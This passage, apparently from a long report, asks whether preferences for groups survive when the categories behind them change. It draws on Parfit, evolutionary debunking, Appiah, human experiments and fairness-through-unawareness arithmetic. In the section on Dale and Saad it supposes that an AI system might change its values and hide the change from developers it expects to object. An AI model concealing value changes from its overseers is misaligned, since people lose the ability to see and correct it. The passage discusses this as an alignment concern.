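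Steuwer accepts Parfit's claims about identity, at least for the sake of argument, but not the moral conclusions Parfit draws from them. Within one life, we usually think it reasonable to accept a burden now for a larger benefit later. If the stages of a life are almost like different people, we might trade off benefits between people just as freely, or we might become stricter within a life and object when a young man puts a heavy burden on his older self. A defender of Parfit can answer that stages have blurred edges and so are poor units for a principle of fairness. Steuwer also doubts that concern for our future selves should fade as our psychological connections to them weaken. Someone who expects to have Alzheimer's disease, and to remember little of their present life, would still be horrified to learn that they will be tortured then, and wouldn't treat it like news about a stranger.

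Even for the self, the first three steps of Parfit's argument lead to rebinding rather than impartiality. He argues that Relation R would justify an egoist's concern for some future person. In ordinary life, this relation picks out the same person as identity does. An egoist who agreed would therefore carry on as before, except that he would care about an exact replica of himself on Mars if a machine destroyed his body and built the replica there. Crisp (2025) makes a similar point in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. An egoist can accept that he is only a connected series of experiences and still hold that reason requires him to make that series go as well as possible.

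Group preferences provide some evidence for Johnston's side. Parfit compares persons to nations and clubs because most people are already reductionists about those. Most people think their country is nothing beyond its citizens, territory and institutions, yet many of them favour their compatriots. If a preference disappeared whenever people stopped believing in a deep fact behind the category it favours, national loyalty would be much rarer than it is.

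However, Johnston does not defend every boundary people care about. In a 1992 passage on the website Stafforini, he says that many everyday boundaries reflect our deepest practical concerns rather than the basic structure of reality. If those concerns "stand the test of criticism", he considers the boundaries as deep as any. A preference for Northerners might fail this test on moral grounds, but on Johnston's view it wouldn't fail merely because we discovered that "Northerner" is not a basic category.

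### Evolution as an explanation of partiality

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason supported two conflicting principles. According to rational egoism, a person's only reason for action is to maximise their own good. Under universal benevolence, each of us must count anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it. Sidgwick could not show which principle should prevail. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution settles the conflict in favour of impartiality.

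Theirs is an evolutionary debunking argument, which uses the origin of a belief to undermine our reasons for holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give a simple analogy. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Applied to impartiality, the argument goes:

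1. A moral intuition loses its force if we can plausibly explain it by evolution, or by some other process that doesn't track the truth.
2. Evolution explains why people believe they may favour themselves and their kin.
3. Evolution does not explain belief in universal benevolence, which would have led our ancestors to spend time and resources on the survival of strangers.
4. Reason explains that belief better. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also let people recognise truths that were no help to survival.
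5. So partial beliefs lose their support, and universal benevolence keeps its own.

Crisp recounts Sidgwick's response to an earlier version of the worry. Darwin had suggested that if people had resembled bees, they would have thought that mothers ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this may cast doubt on particular common-sense rules, but not on an abstract principle that was never part of common sense.

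### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants the claims about evolution and asks which evaluative beliefs would survive them. Universal benevolence requires weighing everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Any familiar answer will include avoiding pain, yet the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest of our evaluative beliefs to explain by evolution. Kahane quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks us to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. The views of well-being that might survive are ones with no obvious reproductive advantage, such as the view that the good life consists in celibate communion with God.

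So either the argument defeats partiality and also the belief that suffering is bad, or something protects the belief about suffering and protects partiality as well. Kahane goes through the likely ways out:

| Way to keep the belief that pain is bad | Kahane's answer |
|---|---|
| Deny that evolution explains it | Favouring oneself helped our ancestors only because they also saw pain and death as bad, so evolution must have selected the two together |
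| Say that reason supports it independently | Many people say the same about partiality |
| Rely on how strong the conviction is | Convictions about partiality are strong too |
| Deny that moral truths are independent of our attitudes | Evolution then undermines neither belief, and impartiality is hard to derive from attitudes that are largely partial |

The rescue agent could face the same problem. If it gives up every value that it holds only because of how its engineers happened to build it, it loses both the extra 0.5 for Northerners and the 1 for each life. It then saves nobody, like the agent whose utility function crashed.

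Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, replies that the belief about pain is very hard to debunk. He suggests that animals hated pain from the start because it really is bad for them, and that evolution then favoured those for whom injury happened to be painful. On this account, evolution explains why injuries hurt but not why we hate pain. He admits that the link between injury and pain may instead have evolved together with our hatred of pain, which would restore Kahane's argument. He finds this implausible because pain seems by its nature to deserve hatred, unlike many other things we merely want to avoid. This is weak support for a claim about the minds of early animals, since an evolved aversion might seem deserved to the creature that has it.

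Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer in a different way. He keeps their view that ethics is objective but combines it with a subjective account of well-being, such as the desire theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Evolution may well have given people their desire to avoid pain, but if pain is bad for them because they want to avoid it, the desire can't be a mistake about some independent fact. The principle of universal benevolence then requires giving everyone's well-being equal weight.

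This repair can also bring group preferences back in, because people have desires about groups. Suppose the rescue agent must choose between one Northerner and one Southerner who want equally strongly to live. Six hundred northern onlookers each want the Northerner saved, with a desire one-thousandth as strong, and four hundred southern onlookers want the Southerner saved just as strongly. If the agent counts all desires equally, it gets a total of 1.6 for the Northerner and 1.4 for the Southerner, so it will save the Northerner, although it has no favourite itself. Parfit mentions a narrower version of the theory that counts only people's desires about their own lives, which would leave out most of the onlookers' wishes.

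### Egoism escapes as well

A separate objection is that the evolutionary argument doesn't single out benevolence. Crisp points out that evolution should favour concern for kin, with some bias towards oneself, rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality. Kahane adds that complete selfishness would have been a poor strategy in the small, close communities where our ancestors lived, so evolution may explain why most people reject egoism. If a principle is safe from debunking because evolution would not have selected it, rational egoism is safe too, and Sidgwick's conflict remains.

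Crisp argues that egoism isn't discredited just because some bias towards oneself was useful in evolution, since arithmetic was useful too and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason. He now leans against egoism because of a direct intuition about value, which doesn't depend on evolutionary arguments. He imagines one planet of rational beings who waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to who benefits. The first group seems to him less rational.

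The objection matters less for group preferences. An egoist cares about nobody else for their own sake, so he has no favourites among Northerners and Southerners. Favouring one's own people is closer to the limited, partial concern that evolution does seem to explain. The debunking argument is therefore stronger against group preferences than against the egoism that troubled Sidgwick, if it can avoid Kahane's dilemma.

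### If races are not natural kinds

An argument about groups themselves has a simpler form:

1. It makes sense to prefer one race to another only if races are natural kinds, whose members share a distinctive nature.
2. Races are not natural kinds.
3. So preferences among races have no basis.

In *Racisms* (1990), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah draws a distinction that shows where this fails. A summary from Oxford University Press defines his terms. Racialism is the belief that each race has an essence, a set of physical or psychological traits that its members have and others lack. Appiah considers this belief false but morally neutral. *Moral status of believing in races* (2024) disputes the neutrality because believing in races involves stereotyping that undermines people's agency. Extrinsic racism justifies discrimination by appeal to supposed moral or intellectual differences between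 races. Intrinsic racism values one race more simply because it is that race.

The rescue agent that favoured Northerners for their supposed first-aid training shows why only extrinsic preferences should disappear under a truer picture. Suppose it gives an extra 1 to anyone with the training and believes that 60% of Northerners and 10% of Southerners have it. If it can't check individuals, it will value a Northerner at 0.5 more than a Southerner. If a survey then shows that the true figures are 40% and 30%, the difference should fall to 0.1, or to zero if the figures are equal. An intrinsic version of the agent assigns the extra 0.5 directly to being a Northerner, so its preference stays the same whatever the survey finds, because it doesn't rest on a belief that the survey could correct. A quiz from Oxford University Press summarises Appiah's view as being that no amount of evidence can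 undermine the intrinsic racist's racism.

People who give extrinsic reasons for a preference don't always change their minds when the reasons fail. Their preference may have been intrinsic all along, with the supposed facts as an excuse, or they may be unable to take in the evidence. Oxford University Press' *Kwame Anthony Appiah*, a set of study questions, notes that Appiah thinks racism involves some sort of cognitive incapacity. The claim that such a preference "should dissolve" is therefore about what a reasonable person would do.

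An intrinsic racist still needs a way to tell who belongs to which race, and everyday ideas about race don't provide a consistent one. Appiah describes a couple in which the wife has one Ghanaian and one British parent and the husband's parents are both Norwegian. One of their sons looks Norwegian, and a friend calls him Caucasian but not his darker brothers. Yet if children get their race from their parents, full siblings must all be the same race. Someone who wants to favour Caucasians must then choose between appearance, which separates the brothers, and ancestry, which doesn't. Learning that the category is confused forces this choice, but the preference can continue under either rule, so a truer picture of race has led to rebinding.

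The study questions also mention a defence of intrinsic racism that compares race to family, on the grounds that people love their relatives without checking that they are better than other people. Appiah finds this unconvincing. One difference is that families usually share a life, while most members of a race are strangers. But the analogy explains why facts about a group can't refute an intrinsic preference for it. A critic would have to challenge the preference directly, perhaps by asking where it came from, which leads back to debunking and Kahane's dilemma.

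### What debunking means for the values of AI systems

Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on appropriate values. They don't assume the arguments are sound. Even a doubtful argument may reduce a designer's confidence in some values, and a capable system might change its own values in response to an unsound one.

Dale and Saad suggest that debunking could filter the values that designers choose. If a system follows the combined preferences of many people, designers might leave out individuals whose preferences come largely from debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. In the flood, this could remove some of the onlookers. But excluding all of a person's preferences also takes away their say on matters unrelated to groups. Debunking could also widen the set of preferences. If people exclude digital minds only because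 of an evolved bias, Dale and Saad think the exclusion might lose its justification.

Developers might also train a system to respond to good debunking arguments, including those against in-group favouritism. But the system might learn too general a lesson. It might give up prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, and then also dismiss the importance of friends and family, even though Dale and Saad think giving them importance may well be warranted.

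Hiding the arguments from the system is unlikely to work. Their premises appear in many places in large data sets, as information about a protected attribute does, and a capable system could find the arguments on the internet later. A system that first meets them after release may change its values unexpectedly. One that has met them in training but expects its developers to reject the result has a reason to hide the change, like a child in a strict religious home who puts off exploring her doubts until she has left.

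Dale and Saad conclude that designers should prefer systems that change their values too little over ones that change them too much, as long as people can correct the systems later. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of the members agree. As a toy test, they imagine three copies of a language model that play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. A tester gives the copies fabricated evidence that evolution explains the belief that premature death is bad. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. A single vote against blocks the killing.

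The drawback of this caution is that a system that already favours Northerners will keep doing so until somebody corrects it. If the parliament inherits that policy and needs unanimity to change it, a single member who favours Northerners can block equal treatment.

### Whether the agent would drop the preference

Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can show only that we lack justification for a moral belief, not that the belief is false. None of these arguments settles the psychological question of whether someone who accepts this will stop acting on the belief.

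Parfit believed in reductionism when he reflected on it, but expected that at some level he would always have doubts. He compared these doubts to the fear he felt at the window of a skyscraper, even though he knew he was in no danger. He also described his greater concern for others as merely a psychological effect, and warned that other people might react differently. Researchers have since tested his prediction on Tibetan monastics. Crisp finds something similar in philosophical disagreement. He thinks he should suspend judgement when equally able opponents disagree with him, but his own views still seem true to him.

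A machine may have no link between justification and motivation. The rescue agent's bonus is a number in its utility function, and the function doesn't depend on whether that number is justified. The agent could understand every argument above, agree that it has no good reason to prefer Northerners, and still send the boat to the Northerner first. It would behave differently only if its design or training had made its values respond to reasons.

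## Studies of people whose categories change

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns learn a view much like Parfit's, that no self persists through a person's life. Buddhist philosophers, like Parfit, expect people who accept this view to fear death less and care more about others. If they are right, a preference for oneself should disappear along with the category "self". In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan monastics with people who hold other beliefs and found the opposite of what they had predicted.

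### Monastics who deny the self

In the first part of the research, 520 people answered questions about the self: 60 monastics living in India, 200 lay Tibetans, 99 Bhutanese Buddhists, 60 Hindus from around Varanasi and 101 Americans, most of them Christian or nonreligious. They rated how far their personality, values and goals would stay the same over a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Every monastic gave a rating of 0 for the five-year period. Participants also rated their belief in a core self that never changes, from 1 to 7. On a separate checklist, they ticked the thoughts that helped them cope with death. One option was that no self stays the same over time anyway.

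Next, 1,585 people from the same populations filled in a questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concerned the destruction of the self. Finally, 1,181 Americans, Indians and monastics imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or let a stranger with the same disease have it. They made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

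| Group | Connectedness with future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Cope with death through the no-self view | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
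| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 0%, nonreligious 9% | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

An impartial person would keep the medicine if the stranger would gain three months and give it away if the stranger would gain a year. Nearly three-quarters of the monastics kept it even when the stranger would gain more than five years, which means they valued each month of their own life more than ten months of the stranger's. The monastics' true average may be even more extreme, since the researchers offered no larger gain.

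Thirty senior Tibetan scholars also answered some of the questions the way they thought a good Buddhist should. The monastics' score for belief in a core self was close to the scholars' 1.53, but the scholars' score for fear of annihilation was 2.23, less than half the monastics' score. The paper's abstract describes the monastics as having a greater fear of death, but over all 31 items they scored about the same as every surveyed group except the Indians. They stood out for their fear of annihilation, the particular fear that the doctrine is supposed to cure.

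Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations. The monastics may have been more honest about what they would do, but then all three other groups must have been less honest, and it isn't obvious which answer sounds better. The monastics may also have thought that a monastic's life does more good than a random stranger's. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief can't explain their fear.

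The researchers favour the explanation that the monastics reject the self in theory but still feel that they have one. Remembering a first kiss makes it seem that you were the one who had it, whatever you believe about persons. The researchers find the same sense of self in Tibetan autobiography, where the revered teacher Milarepa describes his overwhelming grief on discovering his mother's bones as his own experience. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators.

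On this account, the monastics use the new ontology for doctrine and the old one for valuing, much as Dai thinks people do when they learn physics. Nichols and colleagues also suggest that the doctrine may remove the sense that one's self continues into another life while leaving the sense of self within this life intact. Death would then threaten the only self the monastics still feel they have. If so, a partial change of ontology concentrated their self-concern instead of weakening it. The study doesn't test this suggestion, and it can't show that the doctrine caused the fear, because it didn't randomly assign people to monasteries. Lay Tibetans also tended to deny a core self, yet they were no more afraid of annihilation than the Americans.

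### Students and online workers who expect to change

*Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) did use random assignment, and its results look much better for Parfit. In one experiment, 155 people recruited online judged how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Some had to consider two reasons, which seems easy. Others had to consider ten, which seems hard and so suggests to them that their identity is less stable than they thought. Participants then read a passage saying either that people's characteristics stay the same or that they change. Everyone had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

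People who had been led to expect more change gave significantly more than the other group when the money was due in a year, but about the same when it was due in a week. This fits the theory, since few people expect to change much in a week. Another experiment, with 140 Columbia University students, produced the same pattern using only the passage.

The students also made 32 choices between money tomorrow and a usually larger sum in a year. Those who expected to change chose to wait 18.0 times on average, against 21.6 for the others. They cared less about their future selves, which helped the charity when their future selves were paying. But it also made them favour their present selves, so their self-concern had partly shifted to the present and they were still some way from being impartial.

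In another study, participants listed the ten people closest to them, leaving out partners and children, and divided $155 between one of these people now and themselves in the future. They tended to give more to the other person when they felt closer to that person than to their future self. In those cases, according to Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous thank your future self*, the other person got $10 to $20 more than the future self. In a pilot, people felt about 20 points closer to the first person on their list than to themselves in 30 years, but 11 points closer to themselves in 50 years than to the tenth person, who could be an acquaintance. When people care less about their future selves, they therefore seem to shift their concern first to people who resemble or are close to their present selves. This is nearer to rebinding than to equal concern for everyone, although the recipients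 of the charity were strangers.

Bartels and colleagues also mention research that linked a strong sense of connectedness with less unethical behaviour towards others. Weakening that sense might make people more generous but less scrupulous.

### Why the two results differ

Timing doesn't explain the disagreement, because the medicine would have given the monastics an extra six months of life starting six months later, roughly when the American donors were giving up their money. The stakes do differ. Few people would miss a one-in-four chance of $6, and an effect on such a small sum may not extend to half a year of life. But the donors were deciding about real money, while the monastics were responding to an imaginary disease.

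The two groups had also changed their minds about different things. Bartels and colleagues kept the category "self" and altered how much of it people expected to last a year, which is a change in quantity within the old ontology. The monastics had given up the category. The larger change need not have the larger effect on behaviour, because a brief prompt can work on a person's ordinary sense of their future, while a doctrine can remain something they recite and defend. The Columbia students' choices about waiting for money are evidence that the prompt did change how much they valued their future selves. For the monastics, Nichols and colleagues have only self-reports.

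Longer exposure could strengthen or weaken the effect. The donors made their choice soon after reading the passage, and nobody checked whether they were still more generous a month later. The monastics had years to absorb their doctrine, but in that time they may also have become used to affirming it without acting on it.

A fairly easy test would be to offer the monastics the same choices between money tomorrow and money in a year. If they chose to wait as often as other people do, their denial of the self would look like a stated belief that doesn't guide their decisions. If they hardly ever waited, the denial would be affecting their decisions, and their refusal to give up the medicine would need another explanation. For now, the most likely reason for the disagreement seems to be that people's stated beliefs differ from the beliefs that guide their decisions, but neither study establishes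 this.

### Sorting people by race or by team

The best-known experiments on changing group categories concern race. Psychologists had long found that people automatically notice a stranger's race, sex and age. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) doubted that people evolved to notice race. Our ancestors travelled on foot and would hardly ever have met anyone of another race, so noticing it would have given them no advantage. They would, however, have needed to know who was allied with whom. The paper proposed that race is "merely a proxy for coalition", which people learn to use in societies where race predicts alliances.

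They tested this with a memory-confusion task. Students saw photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, and learned that the men belonged to two basketball teams that had fought the previous season. Each team had two black and two white players. The photographs appeared one at a time, each with a sentence from a heated argument, such as an accusation that the other side had started the fight. After 24 sentences and a minute's distraction, the students had to match each sentence to its speaker, which they hadn't expected. They made many mistakes, which showed how they had sorted the men. A student who confused white players with each other more often than with black players had been sorting by race.

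The whole exposure took less than four minutes. The researchers measured the strength of sorting as an effect size, r, from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (the maximum). When all the players wore the same colour, the students sorted by race (0.67) more than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With a new set of photographs, sorting by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

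Kurzban and colleagues tested whether the shirts had simply used up the students' attention. They replaced the black men with white women, so that the teams were mixed by sex instead of race. Sorting by sex fell only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.84, and the students still sorted by team about as strongly as before.

### Replications and a better test

Later results were weaker. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the shirt experiment online with 463 people and published their analysis plan in advance. Sorting by race fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and people still clearly did it. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.8 times as likely if the shirts reduced sorting by race than if they made no difference, which statisticians call anecdotal evidence. They also report that David Johnson and Joseph Cesario failed to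 replicate the effect in 2013 with 175 people, although the trend was in the expected direction. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, pooled nine results and found a correlation of 0.137, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

*The correct way to test the hypothesis* (Pietraszewski, 2021) identified a more basic problem that had gone unnoticed for nearly twenty years. Race was already useless for predicting teams in both of the original conditions, because every team was half black and half white and the sentences made the teams clear. Only the colour of the shirts changed. Testing the theory requires a comparison with people who see the same faces but no teams. The paper also found that the original analysis used a faulty correction for chance errors, which makes its exact figures unreliable.

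Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students, divided among ten conditions. His baseline group saw the same faces and two shirt colours, but the speakers weren't on teams. These students ignored the shirts and sorted strongly by race. Other students learned that the shirts marked rival teams. In some conditions he removed the shirt colours from the memory test, and in one he left them in, which let students match sentences to shirts and probably exaggerated the effect. *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, 2014) had earlier made a similar comparison using members of two charities who were not in conflict and all wore grey.

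| Study | What the researchers added | Sorting by race without it | Sorting by race with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues, first photographs | Team shirts | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, second photographs | Team shirts | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | Team shirts | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, male speakers | Two charities | 0.74 | 0.40 |
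| Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby, female speakers | Two charities | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Pietraszewski, shirts hidden at the test | Rival teams | 0.75 | 0.49 (basketball), 0.53 (soccer) |
| Pietraszewski, shirts visible at the test | Rival teams | 0.75 | −0.07 |

Sex again differed from race. In Pietraszewski's experiment, students sorted by sex at 0.80 in the baseline and at 0.62 to 0.82 when there were teams. So the effect on race seems real, and is probably larger than the shirt experiments alone suggest, but "erased" is too strong a word for most of these results.

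The students kept dividing people into camps, although the original paper's title suggests that the division dissolved. They took up a better sign of who was on whose side and relied less on a worse one, like a rescue agent that switches from accents to birth records. The shirts are especially good evidence of this, because people ignored this arbitrary feature until it marked a team, and then began sorting by it.

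These students were sorting strangers, though, and had no stake in either team. The experiments didn't measure whether they liked anyone more or would have treated anyone better. For evidence of favouritism, Kurzban and colleagues rely on older research in which people favoured their own side even when an experimenter had assigned the sides at random. Together, the two lines of research suggest that favouritism could follow the sorting to a new cue, but no experiment here tests whether one person's favouritism shifts from race to shirt colour. The experimenters also deliberately made race uninformative about team membership. In the flood, accent and surname still predict who is a Northerner, so an agent looking for the old group would have good reason to use them.

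### Teaching that races are not genetic kinds

Genetics lessons change what people believe about a category but not how easily they recognise its members. Genetic essentialism about race is the belief that members of a race are genetically alike, that races are genetically separate, and that genes therefore explain most differences between them. American students and adults guess on average that 37% of human genetic variation lies between races, while the actual share between continental populations is about 5%.

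Donovan, Weindling and colleagues (2024), in *Humane genomics education can reduce racism*, ran a trial with 15 teachers and 1,063 pupils in six American states. Each class took, in random order, three weeks of ordinary genetics and three weeks of lessons on human variation and how genes and environments jointly affect complex traits. Halfway through, pupils who had taken the lessons on variation believed less in genetic essentialism than the others, and the result recurred after the classes swapped. The researchers estimate that the lessons change the belief of about one pupil in 14, with a margin of error from one in 8 to one in 131. In a second trial with 1,001 undergraduates, hour-long online lessons had similar effects, mainly because of the material on variation within and between races.

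The pupils agreed more that race is a social category and that discrimination causes racial inequality, although the lessons hadn't taught them this view. They did not conclude that race is unreal or unimportant, and their agreement with "colourblind" views stayed the same. They kept the category without its supposed genetic basis and gave it a social one, much as people can keep the category "carbon atom" after the discovery of the nucleus.

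It is much less clear whether prejudice fell too. Donovan and colleagues measured pupils' knowledge, beliefs about race, explanations of racial differences and feelings about the lessons. Despite the paper's title, they didn't measure how warmly pupils felt towards people of other races or how they treated them. They cite research linking essentialism to hostility between groups and to a lack of interest in friendships across races, but such a link doesn't show that removing the belief removes the hostility.

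An earlier paper, *Toward a more humane genetics education* (Donovan et al., 2019), reported three trials, with 166, 176 and 721 people, in which similar teaching lowered scores for "cognitive forms of prejudice", meaning prejudiced beliefs more than feelings or conduct. The paper also describes trials of the opposite kind of lesson, in which pupils learned which genetic diseases are common in which races. These pupils came to see the races as more different than they are, and to infer that they differ in intelligence for genetic reasons. This affected their support for policies to reduce racial inequality in education, so a change in belief can affect at least people's political opinions.

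Other researchers sometimes assume that changing people's beliefs about race will reduce their prejudice. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* (2025) describes suitable teaching as likely to reduce belief in genetic essentialism "and thus" racial prejudice. In Appiah's terms, this can hold at most for extrinsic racism, since an intrinsic racist could learn the genetics and still prefer the same people. A trial could distinguish the two kinds of racism by asking pupils to divide money between strangers of different races before and after the lessons.

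### From people to an artificial agent

None of these studies removed a category from anyone's mind. The monastics still had memories that felt like their own, the students could still see skin colour, and the pupils still knew their classmates' races. Engineers can delete "Northerner" from the rescue agent's model, and no human experiment shows what would happen then. The human results may also have causes that an agent lacks. If people sort by race because they evolved to track alliances, an agent without that history has no reason to look for a new sign of alliance, unless its builders or training data give it one.

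The monastics do show that a mind can sincerely reject a category and still make choices that depend on it. So if the rescue agent reports that "Northerner" no longer means anything to it, a tester has learned how it describes the world but still needs to check whom it puts in the boat.

Pietraszewski's criticism also applies to such a test. Suppose the tester gives the new agent birth records and finds that it pays less attention to accents. The agent may have been using accent as a proxy for being a Northerner, or it may now pay less attention to everything about a person. To tell which, the tester needs to know how much weight the agent gave accent beforehand and how it treats a feature unrelated to region, such as age. If the weight on accent falls and the weight on age doesn't, accent was probably a proxy, and removing the birth records should restore the weight on accent.

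## Experiments that delete the group from a model's data

Computer scientists have often deleted race or sex from a data set and retrained a model, usually hoping to make its decisions fairer. The retrained model generally keeps some of the old preference through the remaining features. How much it keeps depends on how well those features predict the group and on whether training still rewards the model for favouring that group.

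### From blindness to awareness

*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) gave an early formal account of why deleting the group from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination. It studied programs that extract rules from past records, such as "refuse credit to applicants from this district". That rule doesn't mention a protected group, but if most people in the district belong to a minority, it works against that minority. This is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to a neighbourhood because of who lives there. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), separated direct discrimination, which is visible in the rules, from indirect discrimination, which an investigator may find only by adding outside information such as census data.

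*Fairness Through Awareness* listed the problem in its "catalog of evils" as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". One of its examples is an informal study in which the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predicted whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer from his Facebook profile would do little to hide it. The paper proposed that designers instead agree on how similar any two people are for a given task, and require the program to treat similar people similarly.

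Hardt and colleagues proposed correcting a trained model by using a different cut-off for each group, so that qualified people in every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. This correction requires group membership as an input, so an agent that had lost the category "Northerner" would have to recover it before applying the correction.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explained the problem to a legal audience. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges, a program trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a similar case at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school's program learned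 from old admissions files and disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had apparently done before.

The testimony also describes a harder case that involves no prejudiced decisions. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. It dropped this feature because neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with race to be worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

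### The arithmetic of a deleted column

The effect of deletion is easiest to calculate in a linear regression, which predicts a score by adding up weighted features. Suppose that loan officers have scored applicants by this rule:

score = α + βX + γG

Here X is a feature such as the applicant's district, and G is 1 for members of a favoured group and 0 for everyone else. The officers give β points for the district and γ points for membership. A statistician can also predict membership from the district with a straight line, G ≈ δ₀ + δX. The slope, δ, is the increase in the chance of membership when X rises by one. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

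score ≈ (α + γδ₀) + (β + γδ)X

So when the statistician deletes G and refits the regression, the coefficient of X changes from β to β + γδ. With several features, each coefficient shifts by γ times that feature's slope in a regression of G on the remaining features. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

For example, suppose there are 200 applicants, half of them in the favoured group. The officers give everyone 50 points, add 10 for members, and give no points for district. Eighty of the 100 members live in the north, as do 20 of the 100 others. Members therefore make up 80% of the people in the north and 20% of the people elsewhere, so the slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After the deletion, living in the north is worth 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6 points.

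The new model predicts 58 for people in the north and 52 for everyone else. The average member therefore gets 56.8 and the average non-member 53.2, a gap of 3.6 points, which is 36% of the original 10. The rescue agent kept the same share when it had only one northern feature. In a linear regression, the surviving share of the bonus always equals R², the fraction of the variation in group membership that the remaining features account for.

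The regression produces this result without any reference to the group. Its coefficients minimize the average squared error. That error would be 25 if the model left out the district and predicted 55 for everyone, and it is 16 with the 6 points for the north. The old scores contain a preference, and the district is the best remaining predictor of those scores.

Deletion can also distort a weight that was justified. Suppose admissions staff give applicants 4 points for public service and 10 for being a man. Half the applicants are men, and half have done public service. Men make up 35% of those who have done it and 65% of those who haven't, so regressing being a man on public service gives a slope of −0.3. Deleting gender from the data therefore lowers the coefficient of public service from 4 to 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1. Most of the applicants who lose credit for their service are women.

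Whether the model's decisions still show favouritism after the deletion can depend on the pass mark. In the loan example, with a pass mark of 55, every member and nobody else originally passed. After the deletion, 80% of members and 20% of the others pass. With a pass mark of 59, every member also passed at first, but nobody passes after the deletion. A tester who looked only at decisions at that mark would see no favouritism, even though the predicted scores still differ by 3.6 points on average.

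### When deletion helps

The arithmetic also shows why deletion works better than its reputation suggests, since it removed 64% of the gap in the loan example. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) found across several data sets and types of model that leaving out a protected attribute could substantially reduce the difference between groups in favourable decisions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

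They focus especially on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. If the model includes the group, it subtracts the same amount from the total for every member of the disadvantaged group. This subtraction changes the probability most near 50%, where the cut-off often lies. For instance, subtracting 0.4 can turn a 55% chance into 45% and reverse the decision, but it lowers a 95% chance only to about 93%. Using the group can therefore make the decisions more unequal than the outcomes in the data, even if the probabilities are correct on average for each group.

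Höltgen and Oliver connect this to model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still treat people differently. An engineer who can choose among such models can match past outcomes without accepting the model with the largest disparity. Höltgen and Oliver accept that deletion is not a complete solution because other features can encode the group. Given their work and the regression formula, it is reasonable to expect deletion to dissolve the preference only partly, with more of it surviving where the group is easier to recover.

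### Master's applications without the gender field

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of a known group preference a model inherits when it isn't given the group. They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

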